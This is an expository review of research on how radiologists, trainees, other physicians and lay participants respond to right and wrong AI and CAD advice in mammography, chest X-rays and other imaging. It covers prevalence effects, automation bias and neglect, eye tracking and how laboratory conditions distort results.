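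Now suppose a radiologist looks at the image, and a suspicious appearance has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a reassuring one 0.1. After the same positive verdict from the software, the chance of cancer is 49% if the image looks suspicious and about 1% if it looks reassuring. A student's impressions are less informative, so suppose their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The student should then answer 16% if the image looks suspicious and about 5% if it looks reassuring. The radiologist should therefore let the image change the answer much more than the student should.

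In the experiment without images, the two groups had the same evidence and made similar mistakes. This suggests that if error rates are printed beside a software verdict, radiologists will misread them about as badly as other people do. The experiment does not show whether a radiologist would abandon a confident reading of an image because the software disagreed.

### Physicians with less training in imaging

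Two experiments included the X-ray images and compared radiologists with physicians who have some experience of X-rays. In the first, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Everyone judged eight cases, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the cases. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but half the participants read that they came from an AI system and half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

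Wrong advice harmed the accuracy of radiologists and other physicians to a similar degree. Radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Labeling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. A hospital therefore cannot conclude that radiologists who say they distrust AI will resist its mistakes.

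No one judged the cases without advice, so the 40% and 38% don't measure harm. Gaube and colleagues also counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct answer, even if the physician then suggested another wrong diagnosis.

Although the groups had similar averages, 28% of the radiologists accepted both wrong suggestions, compared with 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of the radiologists rejected both, compared with 17% of the other physicians. Training seems to have reduced the number of people who were misled, but it did not come close to eliminating the problem. Many of the radiologists were early in their careers, and they were answering an online survey for a place in a raffle, so radiologists at work might do better. But the errors were particularly damaging when the disease was in a part of the chest that readers often overlook, and those parts are just as easy to overlook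 at work.

The second experiment used the same patient cases but gave only correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested whether marking the relevant area on the image helps. The mark improved accuracy by a statistically significant 5.7% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine. The 3.4% improvement among radiologists was not statistically significant.

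The marks appear to have helped both groups, though probably radiologists less than non-radiologists, at least on easy cases. The results are too close to conclude that marks help only non-radiologists. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the difference between the groups is negligible, and the study's statistical model did not test whether the effect of the mark depended on expertise. The radiologists were also right so often without a mark that they had little room to improve, and the mark did help them on the hardest case.

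Neither experiment included lay people. The internal and emergency medicine physicians knew a great deal about disease and had looked at many X-rays. If they accepted wrong advice more often than radiologists did, students would probably accept it even more often, but nobody tested this.

### Equal skill, different responses to software

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* compares four screening radiologists with five non-radiologists who could read mammograms. They read 120 cases with and without interactive computer-aided detection. When a reader clicked on a suspicious place, the software displayed its rating of that place if it had one.

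The table gives the average percentage of cancers that readers located correctly, at settings where they would recall no more than 10% of the healthy cases. For the last column, the researchers calculated a weighted average of each reader's unaided score and the software's score, ignoring what the readers did with the software.

| | Without CAD | With CAD | Calculated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
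| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |

The non-radiologists gained 14 percentage points from the software and the radiologists gained about 4, so an experiment on non-radiologists alone would have overestimated the benefit to radiologists. The radiologists would have gained more if a computer had averaged their scores with the software's, which fits the idea that experts give too little weight to good advice.

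However, there were only nine readers, so a few individuals could have produced the whole difference. One of the four radiologists got worse with CAD, and one non-radiologist went from 18% to 42%. The non-radiologists had also practised on 60 cases, compared with 10 to 30 for the radiologists. Of the 587 places where the software had a rating, radiologists asked about an average of 273 and non-radiologists 331, which may explain part of the radiologists' smaller gain. But the non-radiologist with the largest gain asked about only 196.

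The first column also shows that, without CAD, the radiologists were no better than the non-radiologists. One possible reason is that the researchers chose cancers that the original screening had missed, and a radiologist's training may help least with these. "Expert" therefore describes the radiologists' profession here, and because the groups did not differ in measured skill, the study cannot show how skill changes the response to software.

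A reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues compares readers of different skill. According to *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. For the 44 who were less able to tell cancer from healthy tissue, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers. For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on 15 difficult cancers. The two results involve different cancers as well as different readers, and the size of the loss is uncertain because it comes from only six readers.

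Even the direction of an effect may not carry over from lay participants to clinicians. When the Warwick participants searched for several kinds of mass, the software halved the number of cancers they missed. The best readers in a screening service have much less to gain from the same software, and they may do worse with it on difficult cases.

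## Comparing the test conditions with the reading room

A student in a laboratory and a radiologist in a clinic differ in both training and working conditions, and either difference could explain why the student follows a wrong prompt more often. Giving students and clinicians the same test isolates the effect of training. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. To isolate the effect of conditions, researchers have to test the same clinicians in the clinic and in the laboratory. Researchers have studied prevalence more than any other condition.

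### The prevalence effect in lay people and radiologists

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked lay people to search cluttered displays for target objects. The participants missed about 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and about 30% when 1% did. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms, which is called the prevalence effect. Haste causes some of the misses in these experiments, because participants who can correct their last response catch some of their mistakes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* plots the 2005 results beside results from radiologists, and both groups show the same pattern.

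The radiologists' results come from the clinical study by Evans and colleagues, who inserted 100 cases under fictitious names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a hospital's breast screening work over nine months. This raised cancer prevalence from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

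The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole department as a single observer. The settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. The reported rates give a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so something other than reluctance to report cancer may have added to the misses. Radiologists had CAD marks in both settings, so neither miss rate measures unaided reading.

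### The same task for novices and experts

Several experiments with blood cells instead keep the task the same and change the people. Participants look at a white blood cell and decide whether it is a blast, an abnormal cell that often indicates leukaemia. *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021) tested 96 students and 19 medical laboratory professionals. In one experiment, 57 of the students started at 50% prevalence and then moved to either 10% or 90%. They missed more blasts when blasts were rare and raised more false alarms when blasts were common. The professionals also raised more false alarms when blasts were common. However, according to Trueblood's slides, *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making*, the professionals worked only at 50% and 90%, so we can't tell from this study whether they would miss more blasts when blasts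 were rare.

The 2021 study also suggests that the two groups made similar errors for different reasons. It used a model in which a person gathers evidence from the image until there is enough to support one answer. Prevalence can move the starting point, so that the person leans towards an answer before looking, or it can change how strongly the person takes the same image to favour that answer. The bias in starting point was more pronounced in students, while the bias in weighing the image was more pronounced in professionals.

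In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested experts at a lower prevalence. The 25 novices and 21 experts, who were mostly medical technologists, saw 50% blasts at first and then 20%, without being told either figure. When the computer told them after each cell whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast. The coefficients of the study's statistical model imply that the criterion for reporting one rose by about 0.59 in novices and 0.26 in experts, less than half as much. The shift was significant both in experts who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year and in those who reviewed fewer than 500.

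An effect can even run in opposite directions in novices and experts. In Zhang, Hung and colleagues' *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices reported more fractures. Lyu and colleagues describe a possible reason. In some tasks, people who get no feedback and do not know the prevalence widen their definition of the target as it becomes rarer. A student who is unsure what a fracture looks like can do this more easily than a radiologist.

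### Studies that found no effect on accuracy

Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, changed only what radiologists expected. Twenty-two experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, 15 of which were abnormal. The researchers told one group to expect 9 abnormal images in one reading and 15 in the other. They told a second group to expect 15 and 22, and a third to expect 15 in one reading but gave it no number for the other. The radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly, although they looked at more places and spent longer on each image when they expected more abnormal images.

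This conflicts with the clinical study less than it first appears to. Reed and colleagues measured how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy images across all possible criteria, so a change in criterion alone would not affect the measured accuracy. The expected prevalences were also 30%, 50% and 73%, all far above the level in screening. Health Imaging reports that a later analysis by Reed's group found that what the radiologists were told did change their confidence and search patterns, particularly on normal images.

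Gur and colleagues varied the actual prevalence from 2% to 28%, and their 14 readers of chest images showed no significant change in accuracy, according to Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) in *Systematic review*. Evans and colleagues cite a reanalysis of these data as evidence that the readers' criterion had shifted. But according to Boone and colleagues, the readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rare. If so, the criterion shifted in the opposite direction from the prevalence effect, and the reanalysis does not support the claim that rarity makes radiologists reluctant to report disease.

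Sensitivity did change in another study in the same review, in which six readers looked for blood clots in the lungs. Their sensitivity was 60% when 20% of the cases were positive and 75% when 60% were. Boone and colleagues found only three studies of prevalence, and two of them used prevalences well below those common in research. The evidence therefore better supports a change in how readily radiologists report disease than a change in how well they recognise it. A change in how readily they report it is enough to make a laboratory figure misleading for someone estimating missed cancers.

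### Being told the prevalence and living with it

Telling radiologists to expect fewer cancers does not reproduce the experience of reading hundreds of normal cases in a row. *Exaggerated prevalence effect with the explicit prevalence information* (Zhang and Houpt, 2020) found a larger prevalence effect in lay visual search when people were told the prevalence than when they learned it from experience. Radiologists have both kinds of information, as well as years of habit. In the blood-cell experiment by Lyu and colleagues, experts who began without feedback were already reluctant to report blasts at 50% prevalence (criterion 0.37, compared with 0.04 for novices). This reluctance may come from work in which blasts are rarer.

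Expectations about prevalence can change how radiologists read the same images. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read one set of 47 chest X-rays with clinical histories that suggested different levels of risk. Lyu and colleagues summarise the result as lower specificity with no significant change in sensitivity. But the size of this laboratory effect is a poor guide to what happens in a clinic.

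Each sign of cancer is also rarer than the overall prevalence suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that a particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer than cancer itself. A student who searches for one kind of pasted-in mass doesn't have to look for these rarer signs.

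### Prevalence and AI together

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied AI support at a high cancer prevalence. Three breast radiologists read 758 screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, following a screening service's procedure of two readings and a discussion of any suspicious case. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The table compares their decisions with those other radiologists had made on the same women in ordinary screening.

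| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. But Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, while their readers had become much more willing to report cancer. With the software, the readers moved back towards the usual standard. In ordinary screening, readers already work close to that standard and the same software would have less room to lower their sensitivity, so the last two rows alone are not enough to conclude that AI makes radiologists miss cancers.

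The high prevalence cannot explain all the differences in the table. Discrimination (d'), calculated from the rates, was about 2.4 in the original screening, 1.3 in the reader study without AI and 1.8 with it. The study radiologists discriminated less well than the original ones, so a change in criterion cannot be the only difference. This may be because they had no earlier images or biopsy history, or because they were different radiologists. AI seems to have improved their discrimination even though it lowered their sensitivity, but the sessions with AI always came second, so the order may have contributed.

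### What a prompt is worth at different prevalences

The software in Patterson and Kunar's 2024 experiments had a sensitivity and a specificity of about 67% each. The next table shows what these figures would produce in 100,000 images, at the experimental prevalence and at one closer to that found in screening.

| | 10% prevalence | 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on cancers | 6,700 | 335 |
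| Prompts on healthy images | 29,700 | 32,835 |
| Share of prompts that are right | 18% | 1% |
| Cancers without a prompt | 3,300 | 165 |
| Chance of cancer without a prompt | 5.2% | 0.25% |

A prompt is equally strong evidence in both columns, because it roughly doubles the odds of cancer (0.67 / 0.33). But students and radiologists would learn different things from using the software, since a student sees a correct prompt about once every 15 images and a radiologist would see one about once every 300. A radiologist who read 5,000 cases a year would get about 17 correct prompts and more than 1,600 false ones. Most people would soon stop taking these prompts seriously, so an experiment at 10% prevalence probably overestimates how often radiologists would accept a false alarm from such software.

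The effect on unmarked cancers is harder to predict. At 0.5% prevalence, 99.75% of images without a prompt are healthy, so the software seems very reliable when it marks nothing. But 99.5% of all images are healthy anyway, so a reader could find unmarked images reassuring without having learned much about the software. A reader who ignores the prompts, though, may also ignore their absence.

Better software reduces the problem but does not remove it. The system that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used had a standalone sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 96%, but at 0.5% prevalence, about 8% of its prompts would be correct. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists who work remotely, found that many considered false alarms a major practical barrier. It also cites work showing that when disease is rare, software with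 acceptable accuracy can seem poor to its users.

### How often the AI is wrong, and where

Researchers include extra wrong advice in test sets because they need many examples to measure its effect. Sánchez describes a mammogram experiment in which the first ten suggestions shown to radiologists were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez argues that results from such a test cannot be generalised directly to practice.

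The error rate matters most for the overall balance of benefit and harm. If w is the share of advice that is wrong,

net change in accuracy = (1 − w) × gain from right advice − w × loss from wrong advice

Suppose correct advice raises a reader's accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. If 30% of the advice is wrong, accuracy falls by 2.5 points. If 5% is wrong, accuracy rises by 3.75 points. A study with an enriched test set can therefore make useful software look harmful, even if it correctly measures the effect of each piece of advice.

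Reweighting the results in this way assumes that people respond to advice in the same way however often the software is wrong, which may well be false. People who notice frequent errors may become suspicious, and the experiment would then underestimate the harm from a rare error by software they have learned to trust. The first ten correct suggestions, however, encourage more reliance.

Even weak advice may influence experts. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, gave 37 students and 19 pathologists the blood-cell task, with a red dot before some images to indicate a probable blast. Participants knew that the dot was right 65% of the time. The researchers had expected the pathologists to disregard it, but a model based on both answers and response times showed a small bias towards "blast" in both groups. A signal detection analysis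 of the answers alone found no clear effect in either group, so the influence was probably slight.

A researcher can also make simulated software miss an obvious tumour, whereas real software may have difficulty with the same cases as radiologists. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers had called some images only mildly suspicious without AI. With AI, they cleared 30% of these in one reading position and 48% in the other, but they almost never cleared an image they had rated definitely malignant. A test with conspicuous pasted-in cancers may therefore underestimate how often radiologists abandon a correct finding they are unsure about.

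### The images and the patient's history

Student experiments usually show one image, without the other views and prior mammograms that a radiologist can compare. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that earlier research mostly found higher specificity with prior mammograms and no change in sensitivity. Withholding prior mammograms should therefore increase false alarms, and it probably makes readers rely more on the software because they have less other evidence.

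Differences in the information available to readers may also explain part of the gap between laboratory and clinical reading. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. In *Screening Mammography* (2013), Soh, Lee and colleagues point out that in earlier comparisons of this kind, readers sometimes had computer-aided diagnosis or extra images only in the clinic.

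Soh and colleagues kept the information more similar between the test and the reading room. Ten expert readers reread 200 of their own past cases, and their new decisions agreed reasonably well with the originals. The agreement score was 0.72 to 0.73 with earlier images and 0.69 without them, compared with 0.77 when other readers read one set twice under identical conditions. Overall performance tended to be higher in the test, possibly because the readers found more cancers. However, each set was designed to include ten cancers that the reader had originally found and ten that the reader had missed. Because half the cancers were chosen for having been missed, some improvement on a second reading would be likely even if the laboratory had no effect.

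### Time, feedback and stakes

Students and pathologists both became less cautious under time pressure, answering on less evidence when Trueblood and colleagues cut the time limit from five seconds to one. The students' sensitivity (d') fell from 1.45 to 1.22, and the pathologists' also fell, but not significantly. The same paper cites a study of laboratory staff who screened slides with an automated aid. When their average time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, their false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

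A self-paced experiment may underestimate reliance on AI in a busy clinic, although students who hurry to finish bias the estimate upward. A half-hour experiment would also miss the effects of long sessions. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) examined 2.9 million Norwegian screening readings and found fewer true and false positives later in a batch.

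Feedback has a clearer effect. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, neither novices nor experts adjusted their criterion to the lower prevalence without immediate feedback. Those who had feedback first also stayed cautious in the next block, even though half the cells there were blasts. A screening radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for months or years, so an experiment with immediate feedback can exaggerate how quickly readers adapt to prevalence and to the software's mistakes.

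The evidence on stakes is weaker. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, even though patients' lives were at stake in the clinic and they think motivation was probably higher there. Cancer's rarity in the clinic may have increased misses more than any extra effort reduced them. False alarms have no consequences in the laboratory, which should make people more willing to report disease there. The low specificity in the enriched reader study fits this explanation, but it also fits several others.

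Participants in an experiment typically use the software for an hour or so, while clinicians may use it for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes both over-reliance and the dismissal of alerts. In some studies, trust fell sharply after users saw the system make errors, even though it was performing as expected. Long use could therefore increase or reduce over-reliance, depending on which errors the clinician sees.

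The table gives the likely distortion when a lay experiment stands in for screening work.

| Laboratory condition | Likely distortion | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Disease is common | Too few misses and too many false alarms; too much trust in prompts from inaccurate software | Good for direction of misses; trust is inferred |
| AI is often wrong | Overall benefit too low; harm per error could be too high or too low | Arithmetic for the first; little direct evidence for the second |
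| AI errors fall on obvious cancers | Too little loss of correct but uncertain findings | One small reader study |
| One image, no history | Too many false alarms; probably too much reliance on AI | Moderate for false alarms; reliance is inferred |
| Short, self-paced session | Too little effect of workload and fatigue, unless participants rush | Moderate |
| Immediate feedback | Readers adapt too quickly | Good in one task with both groups |
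| No consequences for patients | Probably too many false alarms; effect on misses unclear | Weak |
| Brief use of the tool | Over-reliance could be too high or too low | Mixed |

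## Checking how radiologists respond to right and wrong AI advice

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) gave ten mammogram readers from the NHS breast screening programme much the same task as the Warwick participants, but with real cancers and commercial software. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then assessed the same cases with it six weeks later. They had a median of 14 years' experience, and cameras tracked their eyes.

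The software scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more. Taib and colleagues chose many cases that the software got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 healthy cases. The table compares the readers' errors on those 28 cases with those of lay participants at 2% prevalence in the 2017 Warwick experiments.

| | Without software | Software wrong |
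|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed: lay participants, one specific cancer | 10.2% | 25.8% |
| Cancers missed: lay participants, several kinds of mass | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Cancers missed: NHS readers | 29% | 61% |
| False alarms: lay participants, several kinds of mass | 13.1% | 47.0% |
| False alarms: NHS readers | 79% | 61% |

When the software missed a cancer, the NHS readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, a drop of 32 percentage points. Lay participants searching for one specific cancer also missed more when the software left it unmarked, but their misses rose by 16 percentage points, half the increase among the trained NHS readers.

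False marks more than tripled the lay participants' false alarms. The NHS readers, however, raised fewer false alarms when shown false marks than when unaided, with their median specificity rising from 21% to 39%.

### Why false marks did not cause more false alarms

According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib and colleagues think readers may dismiss false marks. This is plausible because experienced readers have seen many kinds of harmless tissue that look odd. But readers who ignored every false mark would decide as they would without the software, so specificity would stay at 21%. Something else must have made the readers less willing to recall healthy women in the second round.

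The scores may partly explain this. AuntMinnie shows a healthy case on which the software made three marks, two scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. A score of 35 may well reassure a reader who is worried about an area. The red boxes in the Warwick experiments had no scores, so lay participants could not tell a weak warning from a strong one.

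The order of the two rounds is another possible cause. Everyone read without AI first, and people new to a test with many cancers may recall too many cases at first and fewer later. The AI session also came second in the enriched study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, where sensitivity also fell and specificity rose. Taib and colleagues did not include a group that read the cases twice without AI, which would have shown how much readers change between rounds anyway.

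If the readers had only become more reluctant to recall anyone, they would have raised fewer false alarms but also missed more cancers. On a normal curve, the fall in false alarms from 79% to 61% is a shift of about 0.53 standard deviations. That shift alone would cut sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, so the missing marks would account for only 12 points of the 32-point fall. This calculation is rough because it uses medians and compares different cases, but it shows that the direction of the first result is more certain than its size.

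The choice of cases also matters. The healthy cases were so deceptive that readers wanted to recall 79% of them without AI, leaving little room for false alarms to rise. The cancers were ones that commercial software had missed, and many were probably faint. Faint cancers leave readers unsure, and in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the findings that readers dropped when they had AI were the uncertain ones. In the Warwick experiments, the researchers chose which cancers the software would miss, so the missed cancers were not especially hard to see. This difference in cases may be why the NHS readers lost more than the lay participants did.

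*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older study that gives some support for the direction of the effect. In that study, incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection (CAD) made readers miss cancers they had read correctly unaided.

### Where the readers looked

The eye tracking was meant to show how the misses happened. On cancers that the software had missed, the NHS readers' eyes stopped on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On healthy cases with false marks, each stop averaged 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues interpret the first change as reduced search effort and the second as a quicker, more superficial look at the false marks. Correct software output did not change the readers' eye movements.

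These changes are statistically significant but small. A 6% drop in the rate of stops seems too small to explain a doubling of missed cancers. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, partly because the software had not marked it. If so, their criterion changed more than their attention did, as happened with the students who saw messages in the 2024 study.

Correct AI marks can improve the way radiologists search. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared reading with and without a different commercial system in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. According to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, 12 radiologists with 4 to 32 years' experience read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI, and the Radiological Society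 of North America's article *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that they gave more of their attention to suspicious areas.

Radiologists who focus on the marked areas have less attention for the rest of the mammogram. This helps when the cancer is in a marked area but may do harm when it is elsewhere, a concern that Gommers and colleagues raise in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The two eye-tracking studies are therefore compatible, since Gommers and colleagues report accuracy over all cases, while the largest effects in the NHS study come from cases the software got wrong.

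### How far experience protects

The best-known experiment on experience is the one in which the first ten suggestions were right and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Dratsch and colleagues published it in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to give each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group put in the correct category:

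| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence radiologists, but was surprised that they affected even this group. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct advice would not find out who was most likely to follow wrong advice.

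The differences in the table combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, because they are not measured against unaided reading. The harm alone could be much smaller. In a separate study, ten trainee radiologists working unaided chose the same BI-RADS category as experts for only 47% of breasts, although they were within one category for 89%. If the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment would have been equally accurate unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, and the other 33 points were the benefit of right suggestions. A wrong category may also be only one step from the right one, which is less serious than clearing a woman who has cancer.

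*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) does include a baseline without AI. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had AI for half of the scans, so practice should have affected readings with and without AI about equally. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, usually a normal loop or branch of a vessel.

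Each group of three radiologists gave 30 ratings of these false findings. Radiologists with a year or less in neuroradiology said there was certainly no aneurysm in 19 of the 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. The least experienced group also recommended follow-up MRI scans for the false findings 21 times with AI, up from 9 without it.

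Beginners in the specialty responded to false marks as the lay participants did, but the specialists did not. With three people in each group, the specialists' result could easily reflect who was chosen. The radiologists also worked under favourable conditions, as they knew they were looking for aneurysms and had no clinical workload. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so specialists may resist false marks less in practice.

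Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers in their study assumed that the manufacturer had designed it to miss very little, so they weren't very worried about misses. The NHS result suggests that they should have been more worried. Someone who knows the anatomy can look at a false mark and reject it, but that knowledge is less useful when the software misses an aneurysm, because there is no mark to check.

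### When trainees revise their own readings

The ten trainees in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) had 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. They judged 223 breasts without AI, then saw the same images four weeks later with the software's output and their own first answers.

The trainees changed their BI-RADS category in 216 of the 2,230 readings, or 9.7%. Of these changes, 131 brought them closer to the experts' category and 80 took them further away. The changes usually followed the software's output. When the software found nothing, the trainees lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. When it reported high suspicion, they raised the category 63 times and lowered it 3 times.

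The trainees followed the software far less often than the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment seem to have. One likely reason is that they had already committed to an answer and could see it on the screen. Another is that Cîrlig and colleagues did not include deliberately wrong output, which left fewer chances for a large mistake. The comparison with experts does not measure how many cancers the trainees found or missed, because the experts' categories were opinions too.

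The trainees' confidence changed more than their categories did. In 325 readings they kept the category but changed their confidence, and in 271 of these they cited trust in the AI as the reason. Most changes in confidence were increases. A second look may make anyone more confident, but a trainee who becomes more confident without noticing anything new in the image has less reason to search further.

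### Ignoring good advice

Radiologists also reject advice that is right. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists diagnosed 75 cases from prostate MRI scans, looked at the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Each radiologist disagreed with the AI on about 23 cases, and they changed their minds in only 20% of these. When they overruled the AI, they were right 44% of the time. The AI was right in the other 56%, since the only possible answers were cancer and no cancer.

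The radiologists' accuracy rose from 63.2% alone to 66.2% with AI, while the AI alone scored 69.3%. They would have gained about twice as much by always accepting its answer. The gap between the assisted radiologists and the AI was statistically significant on a subset of 50 cases but not over all 75. A majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists scored 73.3%, higher than the AI alone, so their judgement added something once individual errors cancelled out.

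Chen and colleagues point out that crowdworkers using AI also tend to do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Under-using good advice is therefore another mistake that both experts and lay participants can make. This mistake is easy to overlook in experiments like those at Warwick, where the simulated software was wrong so often that ignoring it was frequently sensible.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report a much larger experiment on how radiologists use advice. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each disease, and the radiologists gave their own. A panel of five chest specialists supplied the correct answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the panel.

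The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists evidently paid attention to the AI, which leaves open why their average accuracy did not improve.

### How radiologists combine their own reading with the AI's

Agarwal and colleagues answer this with a model in which a radiologist weighs two pieces of evidence:

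log odds of disease = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The likelihood ratio again measures how strongly the AI's output points to disease. A perfect reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. The radiologist gives the AI too much weight if b is larger than d, which the model defines as automation bias, and too little if b is smaller, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

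Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the two are independent, the odds should become 19 to 4, a chance of 83%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at only 39%. A radiologist who orders follow-up only when the chance is above 50% would not order it for this patient, although disease is likely.

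In this example the radiologist moved in the right direction but not far enough. If giving the AI too little weight were the only mistake, any decision the AI changed would become the one a perfect reasoner would make. The AI could then never do harm, but the radiologist would lose part of the benefit each time a correct prediction failed to change a wrong decision. A study can therefore find little or no gain from good software even if no radiologist trusted it too much.

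But giving the AI's prediction too little weight cannot explain why AI made the radiologists worse on some cases. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a second mistake, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Both come from the same X-ray, so a shadow that worries the radiologist may already have raised the AI's prediction.

In a hypothetical case, 10% of patients have a disease, a radiologist who sees a shadow puts the chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is higher than 10%, the AI's estimate looks like further evidence of disease, and a radiologist with the estimated weights who counts it as separate evidence goes up to about 50%. But if the AI based its estimate on the same shadow and treated it as weaker evidence, the radiologist should stay at 40% or go down. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of error.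 When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while a perfect reasoner in the model would have lowered them.

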